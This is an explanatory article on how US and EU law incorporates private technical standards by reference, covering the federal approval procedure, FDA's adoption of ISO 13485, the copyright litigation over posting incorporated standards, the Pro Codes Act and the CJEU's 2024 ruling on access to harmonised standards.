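# Incorporation by reference of private standards and its use in AI regulation

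## Making a private standard part of a US regulation

Incorporation by reference gives a document the force of law by naming it in a statute or regulation instead of reprinting its text. Regulators use it mainly for technical standards, which are written rules, specifications or test methods meant for common and repeated use. A standard can fix the dimensions of a bolt or set out how a company should manage quality. Private organisations write many of these standards. They include the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Petroleum Institute in the United States, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a nongovernmental body in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. Standards bodies generally hold the copyright in what they publish, and many fund their work by selling copies.

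A private standard binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it. Once a regulation adopts one, anyone who wants to know what the law requires must obtain a document that a private publisher owns and may charge for. Most arguments about incorporation by reference stem from this.

References to standards differ in legal effect. Some impose a binding requirement, such as the US rule that medical device manufacturers must run a quality system that complies with ISO 13485. Others create a presumption of conformity, as is usual in Europe, where authorities presume that a machine built to a cited harmonised standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. A reference can also matter mainly in litigation. For example, a company sued over an AI system might point to its use of a risk framework named in a statute, either as a complete defence or as one factor in judging whether it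 took reasonable care. The federal procedure described below is designed for binding requirements.

### Why agencies look to private standards first

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their regulations and purchasing, instead of government-written standards, unless doing so would be inconsistent with law or "otherwise impractical". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, explains how to apply the Act in its Circular A-119. OMB (2016) gives mostly practical reasons for this preference, such as saving the government the cost of writing its own standards and drawing on private expertise. A World Trade Organization agreement also obliges the United States to base its technical regulations on relevant international standards unless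 those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

The preference covers only standards developed by bodies whose procedures are open to interested parties and balanced enough that no single interest dominates. The body must also provide due process and a way to appeal, and it must decide by general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

Private standards are the default, but agencies have considerable discretion to depart from them. An agency may reject a consensus standard as "impractical" if it would fail to serve the agency's needs or would impose more burdens than an alternative. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use a private standard from outside the consensus process, ask a standards body to write one, or write its own. If a standards body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, however, the agency is supposed to wait for it, and preferably to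 take part in the drafting. An agency that chooses a government-unique standard over a consensus standard must send OMB a written explanation through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Circular also has a passage on access. When an agency judges whether a standard is "reasonably available", it should consider:

- whether the standards body will offer free read-only access on its website during the comment period;
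- what copies cost regulated and other interested parties, cumulatively, and whether those parties can bear it;
- how far the agency's policy, or public scrutiny of its programmes, depends on access;
- whether the standards body can supply a summary that a reader without technical training can follow.

OMB says the absence of one or more of these considerations should not by itself stop an agency from using a standard.

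The 2016 text of A-119 still appears to be in force. OMB's *Circulars* lists no later revision, but this is weak evidence because the newest entries on the list date from 2023. The Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) is better evidence. That page, dated 30 April 2026, still offers templates for the department's annual reports to OMB on its use of consensus standards.

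### The federal procedure in order

The legal basis is a sentence in the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1). Ordinarily, if an agency fails to publish a required rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, it cannot hold people to that rule unless they had actual notice of it. The sentence treats "matter reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby" as published once a Federal Register document incorporates it by reference with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register.

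The Director heads the Office of the Federal Register, a part of the National Archives. The approval rules are in 1 CFR Part 51, *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the permanent collection of federal rules. The section on requests still had its 2014 wording in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?* (2014), part of the government's continuously updated online edition. An agency goes through these steps:

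1. **Check eligibility (section 51.7).** The publication must consist of published standards, specifications, data or similar material, and must be reasonably available to the people affected and usable by them. The Director assumes that a publication by the requesting agency itself is unsuitable, unless it has "unique or highly unusual qualities". Text that has already appeared in the Federal Register or the United States Code does not qualify.
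2. **Write the preamble to the proposed rule (section 51.5(a)).** The agency summarises the standard and discusses how interested parties can get it, or what the agency did to make it available. It makes no formal request yet, but the Director will return a document that lacks this material.
3. **Request approval for the final rule (section 51.5(b)).** The agency sends a letter at least 20 working days before it intends to submit the rule for publication. It encloses the rule and makes sure that a copy of the standard is on file at the Office. The final preamble again summarises the standard and explains how to obtain it. Once the request is complete, the Director has 20 working days to answer.
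4. **Use the required wording (section 51.9).** The regulation must contain the words "incorporated by reference" and cite 5 U.S.C. 552(a). It must give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, make clear that the publication is a requirement, and state where readers can examine and obtain copies.
5. **Amend the rule to adopt a change (section 51.11).** The agency publishes notice of the change in the Federal Register, amends the CFR, files the revised text and notifies the Director in writing.

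Under section 51.1(e), publishing a rule in the Federal Register does not by itself mean that the Director has approved a reference it contains.

### Why old editions stay in force

Part 51 limits approval to one edition and expressly excludes later amendments and revisions, so every federal incorporation under it is a static reference. A dynamic reference would adopt whatever edition is current. The restriction makes sense because a dynamic reference would let a private committee change a federal regulation by voting for a new edition, without the agency giving the public notice or a chance to comment.

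The drawback is that standards bodies revise their standards more often than agencies revise their rules, and an old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. As of early 2015, there were roughly 10,000 incorporated standards, according to Columbia law professor Peter Strauss in The Regulatory Review's *We Decline to Define ‘Reasonably Available’*. About two-thirds were at least 20 years old, and the standards bodies had superseded almost all of them.

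The Office of the Federal Register cannot update outdated references itself, because it has no power to amend another agency's regulations. From 1979 to 1982, it tried approving incorporations for one year at a time. The Office of the Federal Register (2014) later called this "neither practical nor efficient". Under OMB's Circular, agencies should instead review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if someone shows a pressing reason. They can make uncontroversial updates by direct final rule, a shortened form of rulemaking, and should explain why if they do not adopt the newest edition. One sound reason would be that the new edition adds more cost than benefit. But the approval has no expiry date, so the old edition remains binding if an agency misses a review.

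A company trying to comply therefore needs to buy the edition that the regulation cites, even if the publisher's shop lists a newer one first. If the publisher has discontinued the old edition, the company may have to buy it from a reseller or consult the government's copy.

### The dispute over "reasonably available"

In February 2012 Strauss and others petitioned the Office to define the statutory phrase as meaning free and online. Under their proposal, an agency would have to show that people could read a proposed standard without charge throughout the comment period, and a standard not available free online would be ineligible for incorporation. The petitioners argued that Congress had allowed incorporation to save paper, and that the web had removed the need.

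The Office of the Federal Register granted part of the request. Its *Incorporation By Reference* (2013) proposed that agencies either discuss what they had done about access or summarise the standard, and the final rule of November 2014 required both. The Office also refused to define "reasonably available", and some of its reasons were better than others.

The best of them concerns enforcement. Suppose a standards body takes down its free copy a year after the rule takes effect. Only the agency that issued the rule can amend it, so the Office of the Federal Register could only add an editorial note to the CFR. Some commenters suggested that approval should then lapse automatically. The Office replied that nobody would know whether a given requirement was enforceable. That seems right, and such uncertainty would be a serious defect in a safety rule.

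The Office also argued that its authority was limited. It said that no statute mentions free online access, and that requiring it could lead agencies to write their own standards again, contrary to the 1995 Act. It described itself as a procedural agency without the expertise to tell other agencies how to make rulemaking decisions or to judge how a standard's price affects a particular industry. It also declined to treat incorporation as ending a standard's copyright, a question courts have since considered.

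In 2013 the Office also made a weaker argument, that the law is not always free. It pointed out that a full yearly subscription to the Federal Register cost $929 and that Congress had authorised fees for online access. But the same statute ties those online fees to the incremental cost of dissemination, and the government has chosen not to charge them, whereas a standards body sets its own price.

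Strauss mainly objects that Congress gave the judgement about availability to the Director, who has passed it to the agencies. Part 51 explains in some detail what makes a publication "usable", including whether it is bound and numbered, but has nothing comparable on whether people can get it. The Office ignores the price and terms of sale. Agencies must now discuss access in the preamble, but that discussion does not carry over into the CFR, where people look up the law in later years. Strauss calls the result an affront to the principle that nobody can copyright the law.

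Strauss has the better case on the narrow question of the definition. The enforcement problem is a reason not to make free online access a permanent condition of validity, but the Office could still have given the phrase some content by requiring, say, free reading during the comment period and checking for it once. The Office considered separate tests for the proposed and final stages but rejected them as too much work, citing a more complex approval system that it had tried in the late 1970s and abandoned in 1982. That concern about staffing may be fair for a small office, but it has little bearing on what the statute means.

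The Office also declined to define the "class of persons affected", but suggested that the phrase could cover only those who must directly comply. On that reading, the statute guarantees some access to a device manufacturer but none to a patients' group. OMB did not define reasonable availability in 2016 either. It considered this the Office's job by statute, although the Office had declined to do it little more than a year earlier.

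### A worked example: ISO 13485 and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated quality systems at medical device manufacturers since 1978 and last rewrote the rules substantially in 1996. To sell abroad, many manufacturers also had to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management in medical devices. The two sets of requirements had grown very similar, and FDA proposed to merge them in February 2022. The final rule, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. FDA estimated net savings of about $532 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate. The rule took effect on 2 February 2026.

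Section 820.10 of the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) requires a manufacturer to document a quality management system that complies with the applicable requirements of ISO 13485 and with FDA's additions. Failure to comply makes the device "adulterated" under the federal drug and device statute and exposes the device and the people responsible to regulatory action.

The regulation covers finished devices intended for human use, including software, so a company whose AI product counts as such a device must meet ISO 13485. The standard's design and development clause applies to all devices in the two higher risk classes, and to devices in the lowest class if software automates them. The regulation does not bind a firm that only supplies a model as a component of another company's device, because its definition of a component includes software. FDA encourages component makers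 to consider the regulation, and their customers may require them by contract to follow it.

FDA also had to decide how much of the standard, and of the documents around it, would become law. Any drafter who incorporates a standard meets the same questions:

- **Documents that the standard cites.** ISO 13485 depends on vocabulary from another standard, ISO 9000, so FDA incorporated the clause of ISO 9000 that contains the definitions. It did not incorporate ISO 14971, on risk management, or any of the other standards that ISO 13485 mentions.
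- **Introductions and notes.** FDA incorporated the whole introduction. It treats the notes as helpful explanation with no legal force.
- **Conflicts.** The federal statute and FDA's other regulations prevail over the standard. The statutory definition of "device", for example, displaces ISO's definition of "medical device".
- **Certificates.** Compliance with ISO 13485 alone does not satisfy the regulation, because FDA added requirements of its own on matters such as device identification and complaint records.

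Commenters objected that the standard was copyrighted and might cost money, and asked FDA to make it available for free. FDA pointed them to a website run by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where anyone can read the text for free in a read-only format. The preamble also lists a reading room in Rockville, Maryland, and purchase from ISO, but does not give the price. ISO (2016) charges 196 Swiss francs for the 36-page document, and the American Society for Quality's *ISO 13485:2016* (2016) lists a softcover copy at $321.

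| Route to ISO 13485:2016 | Cost | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | CHF 196 from ISO; $321 from ASQ | A copy to keep and annotate | The seller sets the price and terms |
| Reading-room inspection | No purchase, but a journey for most people | The full text, on site | Few locations for a rule that applies nationwide |
| Read-only access through ANSI | Free | The full text on a screen | Read-only sites limit copying and printing, and the publisher can withdraw the text |

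For a manufacturer, the price is trivial compared with the cost of running a quality system, and its staff will want a copy they can mark up. The free portal matters more to people outside the industry, such as a researcher or a patient who wants to check what the law requires of a device. It saves them a trip to Maryland, but commenters on the 2014 rule pointed out that a standards body can remove a free copy or start charging for it at any time, and that some sites make readers sign a release first.

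Section 820.7 of the codified regulation also directs readers to FDA's reading room, the National Archives and ISO's online shop, but doesn't mention ANSI's free site. Most readers would start from the regulation, so they would learn where to buy the standard but would have to go back to a 2024 preamble to find out where to read it for free. Strauss had predicted nine years earlier that this kind of information would be lost.

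The edition problem has not yet arisen here, partly by luck. When commenters asked how FDA would handle a new version of ISO 13485, it replied that it would evaluate any revision and, if appropriate, amend the regulation through ordinary rulemaking and seek new approval under Part 51. FDA also sits on the ISO committee responsible for the standard, so a revision should not surprise it. ISO reviewed the 2016 edition in 2025 and confirmed it without changes. BioWorld's *FDA dodges QMSR bullet as ISO rejects changes to 13485* treated this as a narrow escape for the agency. FDA's rule took effect four years after it was proposed. If ISO had issued a new edition in 2025, US law would have been tied to an outdated edition from the day the rule took effect, and manufacturers that sell abroad would again have had to work to two versions.

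## Copying and posting standards that have become US law

FDA can send readers to a free copy of ISO 13485 only as long as the publisher keeps one online. A library, newspaper or software company could remove that dependence by posting the text, if copyright law allows it. US courts have given two answers. One is that a standard loses its copyright once a government adopts it, so anyone may print it, sell it or build a product on it. The other is that the copyright survives but some copying is fair use, a defence the copier must prove from the details of what it did. The two most important recent appeals rest on fair use, which gives publishers less certainty.

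### Whether adoption ends the copyright

The leading case for the first answer is *Veeck v. SBCCI* (2002). Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, bought a model building code from its publisher, the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), and posted it as the law of Anna and Savoy, two small towns that had adopted it. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Veeck, nine to six. The majority relied on nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions that nobody can own the law, and on the merger doctrine. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, and once a town enacts a code, the code's exact words are the only way to state what the law is. SBCCI kept its copyright in the model code as a model.

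*Veeck* is of limited help with most standards. SBCCI wrote its code for towns to enact, and the majority distinguished laws that merely refer to a work written for another purpose. In one such case, in 1997, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let the American Medical Association keep its copyright in medical procedure codes that a federal health programme required. Many incorporated standards are more like those procedure codes than SBCCI's building code. ASTM International, a large US standards body, writes specifications for steel pipe because mills and builders need them, whether or not a government cites them. However, a divided Fifth Circuit panel found another set of codes uncopyrightable in 2024. Mealey's *Code Publisher Seeks Rehearing After 5th Circuit Finds Codes Uncopyrightable* (2024) reports that the codes' Canadian developer asked for a rehearing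 and disputed that the codes were effectively law in Canada.

The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). A private company had drafted annotations to Georgia's official code for a state commission, and Georgia claimed copyright in them. As The Architect's Newspaper's *Recent court decisions on the business of building codes are a boon* (2020) recounts, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the five-justice majority that rejected the claim. The majority based its decision on who the author was, because judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties, even if the text has no legal force.

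That test helps standards bodies such as ASTM because they are not legislatures. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) accordingly treats the decision as leaving privately written standards unresolved. The Association of Research Libraries reads the decision more broadly, and argued in a letter to Congress, *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes (Pro Codes)* (2026), that courts have already applied the rule against owning the law to incorporated standards. That is a fair description of the law in the Fifth Circuit, but it overstates the law in the rest of the country.

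### The suit against Public.Resource.Org

Public.Resource.Org, the winner in the Georgia case, is a small California non-profit that posts legal documents online and later brought a similar case in Europe. After it posted hundreds of incorporated standards, ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, sued it in Washington, D.C., in 2013.

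In 2017 the trial court ruled for the standards bodies on nine standards and ordered Public.Resource.Org to stop posting them. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2018 and sent the case back for a fuller record. It did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it is adopted into law, because fair use might settle the case. In 2022 the trial court reviewed 217 standards individually. It allowed Public.Resource.Org to post 184 in full and one in part, and refused the other 32. Those 32 had not become law, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc*. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in September 2023 and saw no need for an injunction, because Public.Resource.Org had promptly taken the 32 down.

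Under the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. On the first factor, the D.C. Circuit found that the standards bodies publish good engineering practice, whereas Public.Resource.Org published only standards that had become law, including editions the bodies had since replaced or withdrawn. The court considered this use "transformative", meaning that it had a new purpose, even though Public.Resource.Org changed no words.

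The second factor also favoured copying, because technical standards are factual and copyright protects fiction more strongly. Under the third factor, copying a whole work usually counts against the copier, but when an agency gives legal effect to a whole standard, people need all of it to know their duties. The court applied the same reasoning to explanatory and background passages, which help readers interpret the binding ones.

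The fourth factor was the only close one, and the standards bodies' evidence on it was weak. Although Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about fifteen years, the standards bodies offered no economic analysis that showed harm. ASTM's sales had grown over that time. NFPA's had fallen recently, but its sales normally move in cycles, and ASHRAE pointed to no evidence of its own losses. The court called the factor equivocal and found fair use overall. It limited that holding to non-commercial posting, leaving open whether a company could post standards for profit.

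### The suit against UpCodes

UpCodes, a for-profit startup founded in 2016, runs a searchable library of building codes. Anyone who opens an account can read and copy the codes for free, and subscribers pay for extras such as annotation and AI tools. In April 2024 UpCodes added ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence, and ASTM sued.

Philadelphia's building code incorporates those ten standards indirectly, without naming them. The city adopted the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, a model code from a private publisher, which cites the standards and makes them part of the code "to the extent of the reference". Tushnet (2024), in *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law*, notes that each violation of the Philadelphia code can bring a fine of up to $300 a day.

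ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge, Brody (2024), refused in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc., et al*. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed that decision on 7 April 2026. Restrepo (2026), writing for the panel in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, adopted the D.C. Circuit's reasoning on the first three fair use factors. ASTM had not explained why it should matter that the law incorporated its standards indirectly, through another code, and the court saw no reason why it should.

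Restrepo used one of the ten standards, A252, to show why UpCodes could copy the supposedly optional parts. A252 covers steel pipe piles, and its mandatory text allows a pipe's wall to be at most 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness. A builder would look up the resulting minimum for each size in a table in a "non-mandatory" appendix. Under the opinion, a code's mere mention of a standard does not entitle UpCodes to post the whole standard, because the scope of the reference determines how much has become law.

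The court gave UpCodes' profit motive less weight than ASTM had hoped, reasoning that customers pay for the company's tools and get the standards for free. It accepted that the free standards probably bring in some business, but found the record too vague to show how much.

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* criticizes the Third Circuit's analysis of the purpose of UpCodes' copying. In *Warhol* (2023), the Supreme Court told courts to look at what a copier actually does with a work. The Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, says the Third Circuit instead relied on UpCodes' mission statement, and that any company can describe its mission in public-interest terms. It also sees little difference between UpCodes and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that lost a 2024 appeal over lending out scanned books.

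Restrepo had dealt with both points. A scanned book serves the same purpose as the printed one, which is to be read. As for UpCodes, the opinion expressly sets aside the company's intentions and relies on its practices. The site shows the adopted edition even after ASTM has replaced it, and posts only standards that a law has adopted. Readers must choose a jurisdiction before they can open a standard, and they see any local amendments. The court's argument is stronger, because a site that pirated standards while claiming to serve the public would have no reason to do any of that.

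The Alliance's argument about money is stronger, and better evidence for it could change the result. The court conceded that ASTM and UpCodes both serve professionals who want to comply with the rules, and free text is an obvious way to attract paying subscribers. In a separate suit by NFPA, a federal trial court in California found that UpCodes does use free content in this way. Restrepo gave that finding little weight because ASTM had not shown what evidence supported it and the California court had to read the record in NFPA's favour at that stage.

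ASTM may get the chance to supply it. The ruling means only that UpCodes will probably win, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) describes it as a preliminary finding. The case now returns to the trial court. As of June 2026, the coverage list in Law360's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al* had no entry after the April decision, but ASTM still had until early July to petition the Supreme Court, so the list does not show whether it did.

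The Third Circuit has since ruled against another company that wanted to make legal research easier. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search engine on memos that its contractors had built from thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of points in court opinions that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. In an order of 27 April, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the court asked both sides what the UpCodes decision meant for the appeal. On 29 September, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, for a panel that included Restrepo, that ROSS's copying was not fair use. ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The court opinions were free for anyone to copy, but the headnotes were private commentary on them.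 Anyone who publishes standards should take similar care with handbooks and guides that no law has adopted.

### Whether free copies destroy the income behind standards

Standards bodies argue that free copies will take away the money that pays for new standards. This is plausible, because ASTM earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards, and a free copy is a good substitute for a paid one. If the losses were large enough, ASTM would write fewer standards, and governments would have to pay for technical work they now get for free. The Third Circuit took this seriously as a harm to both the public and ASTM.

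Neither lawsuit has produced much evidence of lost sales. ASTM showed that a modest number of people who opened its standards on UpCodes were known ASTM subscribers or shared an email domain with one. It did not show how many, if any, had cancelled, or what share of its sales comes from standards that laws incorporate. ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards, and sales of the individual PDFs fell significantly after those updates. In the earlier case, the standards bodies could not measure a loss even after Public.Resource.Org had been posting their standards for many years.

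The gaps in the evidence are also a risk for UpCodes, because fair use is a defence and the copier bears the burden of proof. Restrepo quoted the Supreme Court's warning that a defendant will struggle without favourable market evidence. Treating the fourth factor as a tie is slightly generous to UpCodes when nobody knows how large the relevant market is. The ten standards had been on the site for only about six months when Brody ruled, so subscribers had had little time to leave. ASTM also sells a package of more than 2,300 construction standards that building codes cite, and the Third Circuit said it needed more facts about that product.

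The argument from outdated editions won't always work, either. It would not help someone who posted ISO 13485, because the edition in FDA's rule is still current and a free copy would compete with sales of it. The same goes for any standard that a government adopts while it is new. The more promptly a regulator updates its rules, the weaker this part of the fair use defence becomes, which makes it harder to keep the law both current and free to read.

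### The Pro Codes Act

Supporters of the standards bodies want Congress to settle the matter by passing the Pro Codes Act (H.R. 4072 in the House and S. 4145 in the Senate). The bill would let a standard keep its copyright after a law incorporates it, provided that the standards body puts the incorporated text online for free. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the body could require readers to open an account, as long as it charges nothing and does not misuse their personal information. Anyone who accuses a body of breaking these conditions would have to prove it.

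The bill would largely displace *Veeck* for standards bodies that comply. Its effect on the other cases is less obvious, because the D.C. and Third Circuits allowed copying without deciding that any copyright had ended, and the bill leaves the fair use defence in the statute. It would still make that defence harder to win, because a standards body could point to a free public website. That would be a much stronger argument than the one ASTM made to the Third Circuit, that it gives a free copy to anyone who cannot afford one. The court was unimpressed because the process looked opaque and nothing showed that anyone had used it to get the ten standards.

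NFPA supports the bill. It already lets people read its codes online for free, so it would give up little and would gain a firmer right to stop others from posting them. Its president, James Pauley, was a witness at a subcommittee hearing scheduled for 21 April 2026 and announced in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting U.S. Leadership in Codes Development and Enhancing Public Access* (2026). Keith Kupferschmid, the Copyright Alliance's chief executive, also submitted testimony (*Statement of Keith Kupferschmid*, 2026).

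ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, opposes the bill even though it sells standards itself. The bill's terms are worse for a body that does not already post its standards, because it would have to open them to the public to keep a copyright it believes it already has.

The Association of Research Libraries objects from the other direction, arguing that the bill would entrench read-only websites and let publishers forbid people to download, annotate, translate or text-mine the law. It adds that people can already share incorporated standards "without any liability for copyright infringement", which overstates what two fair use rulings, one of them preliminary, established. Its practical objection is stronger. A read-only page is enough for a builder who needs to check one clause, but libraries need the right to copy old editions in order to preserve them.

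An earlier version of the bill fell two votes short of passing the House in July 2024. The vote was 248 to 127, but party leaders had brought the bill up under a fast-track procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, which was 250. The current House bill, H.R. 4072, went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 June 2025, according to GovInfo. The Senate bill followed on 19 March 2026 and was still in committee at the start of September, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4145 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

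### What a publisher can safely post

Under the current rulings, a publisher who wants to put an incorporated standard online should:

- Post the exact edition that the law names, even if it is out of date, and leave newer editions alone until a law adopts them.
- Check how much of the standard the law adopts. If a rule requires compliance with all of it, the notes and appendices can go up too. With ISO 9000, for example, only the clause that FDA adopted is safe.
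- Present the text as law. That means naming the jurisdiction and the provision that cites the standard, adding any local amendments and charging nothing to read it. Neither court approved selling copies or training an AI system on them.
- Consider where a lawsuit might come, because the rulings differ in strength.

| Court | Ruling | How far a publisher can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | An enacted model code has no copyright as law | Strong for codes written to be enacted, less certain for standards that a law only cites |
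| D.C. Circuit | Non-commercial posting of incorporated standards is fair use | Strong for non-profits, but silent on businesses |
| Third Circuit | Free posting by a for-profit site is probably fair use | Provisional until the trial court has a full record |
| Other circuits | No comparable fair use ruling on appeal | Persuasive authority only; the Ninth Circuit upheld a copyright in 1997 |

Anyone who posts a standard may be sued in a court that is less favourable to them than others. Public.Resource.Org is based in California but had to defend itself in Washington, D.C., and UpCodes has faced suits in both California and Pennsylvania. A non-profit that posts superseded editions for free faces little legal risk in most places, but a company that wants to post an edition that is still on sale would be wise to ask for a licence first.

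## Obtaining European harmonised standards after the 2024 ruling

The US cases concern people who already had a standard and wanted to post it. In Europe, the main dispute has been over getting a copy from the European Commission, the EU's executive, without paying a publisher. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had been wrong to withhold four standards, and its reasoning applies to many others. The ruling did not remove the standards' copyright, so a reader in Europe can request a free copy as of right but takes a serious legal risk by reposting it.

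### From the Commission's request to the shop

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets the procedure. It recognises three European standards bodies: CEN, which covers most products and services, CENELEC for electrical equipment, and ETSI for telecommunications. A harmonised standard goes through five stages:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the three bodies to write a standard in support of a particular EU law, and sets a deadline. A committee of member states votes on the request first. The European Commission posts drafts of these requests online, including a recent one on personal protective equipment. The standards body has one month to say whether it accepts.
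2. **Drafting.** Experts, many of them from industry, write the text in technical committees, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The reform reported in EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022) reserved the main decisions on requested standards for delegates of the national bodies.
3. **Assessment.** The Commission and the standards body check the text against the request. The Commission also pays outside consultants to review drafts.
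4. **Citation.** If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission publishes its number and title in the EU's Official Journal, without the text. Products that meet the standard then enjoy the presumption of conformity. The citation names one edition, so a newer edition has no such effect until the Commission cites it too.
5. **Sale.** National bodies adopt CEN and CENELEC standards as their own and sell them, for example as "DIN EN" standards in Germany. Prices vary widely between countries for the same technical content, and the Estonian body is a well-known cheap source. ETSI lets anyone download its standards for free.

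The Regulation requires national bodies to make access easier for small firms, for instance by offering free abstracts and special rates. It does not require them to provide the full text for free.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A manufacturer can legally ignore a harmonised standard and show in some other way that its product meets the law, but this can be more burdensome. Under the Toy Safety Directive, a toymaker that applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements can check its own production and put the toy on the market, while one that departs from them must send the toy to an independent testing body for approval. Few small firms would choose independent testing just to avoid buying a standard.

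Some EU laws require companies to use particular standards. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, limits the amount of nickel that jewellery and similar articles may release onto the skin. Companies must use CEN's test methods to prove compliance, and a different test does not suffice, however good it is.

### Two earlier rulings

*James Elliott* (2016) began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked. The builder blamed the crushed stone under the floors and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, the national version of a harmonised one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the harmonised standard meant. The CJEU held that it had the power to interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission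 requests them, checks them and gives them legal effect by citing them. The CJEU added that the standard did not dictate how the Irish court should decide whether the supplier had broken the contract.

In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the law itself made the standards mandatory. The Tobacco Products Directive requires laboratories to measure cigarette emissions by named ISO methods, whose text the EU never published. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understate what smokers inhale, because a smoker's fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that the test machine leaves open. The CJEU upheld the Directive. It held that unpublished standards can bind companies that have access to the official text through their national standards body, but not the public at large.

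That distinction is sensible for cigarette makers, who can afford the standards and help to write them. It is awkward as a general rule, because the same provision of a directive then binds only those who could obtain the standard it refers to. The CJEU also did not say that access had to be free, so a company that can buy the text has access to it.

### The ruling on the toy standards

In September 2018 Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit that campaigns for access to information, asked the Commission for four CEN standards. Three concerned toys and covered chemistry sets, other chemical toys, and nitrosamines, which can form in rubber and some of which cause cancer. The fourth described a method for simulating wear on coated articles before a nickel test.

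They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to documents that EU institutions hold. Article 4(2) requires an institution to refuse access if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The Commission refused the request, and confirmed its refusal in January 2019.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in July 2021. It accepted that the Commission had enough evidence of copyright in the standards, and that giving them away would harm CEN's commercial interests. It found the applicants' public interest argument too general. It also gave weight to a competing public interest in maintaining the European standards system, which depends partly on sales.

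The two non-profits appealed, arguing that the standards were not validly protected by copyright and that the public interest outweighed any protection they had. On 5 March 2024 the Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges that hears the CJEU's most important cases, accepted the public-interest argument and annulled the refusal. According to the headnote to the CJEU's *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (2024), the decision was based on the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance.

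The CJEU started from *James Elliott*, which held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private bodies draft them. It then found that, in practice, a company that uses a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity, whereas one that proves safety some other way faces extra expense and administrative trouble. The nickel standard had a stronger legal effect, since REACH made it mandatory. The rule of law requires that people can find out what their rights and duties are, and the CJEU applied this to consumers as well as manufacturers. Someone who buys a chemistry set, for example, may want to check whether it meets the rules meant to protect children.

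The General Court had treated lost income as a serious reason to refuse disclosure. The CJEU did not weigh it against the public interest case by case, so the Commission would have to disclose a standard of this kind even if a European standards body proved that it would lose income. In the US fair use cases, by contrast, proof of lost sales could still defeat the fair use defence of a website that offers standards for free.

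The ruling annulled only one refusal, but LexisNexis' *Overriding public interest requires disclosure of EU harmonised standards* (2024) concludes that the reasoning applies to other harmonised standards that are mandatory or create a presumption of conformity. That must be right, since almost nothing in the argument was specific to toys. It is less clear whether the reasoning covers other documents that a harmonised standard cites. If a test method appears only in a second standard that the Commission has never cited, a reader may need that text as much as the harmonised standard itself, but it has no legal effect of its own in the sense the CJEU described.

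### What the CJEU left open

The CJEU did not decide whether the four standards are validly copyrighted, because it had accepted the public-interest argument and did not need to rule on the other ground. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), issued on the day of the ruling, welcomed that the judges had not followed their Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, who had proposed denying copyright to harmonised standards in general. The title slightly overstates the outcome, because although the protection survived, the CJEU did not endorse it. The ruling set aside the General Court's judgment, including what that court had said about copyright, and made no copyright findings of its own.

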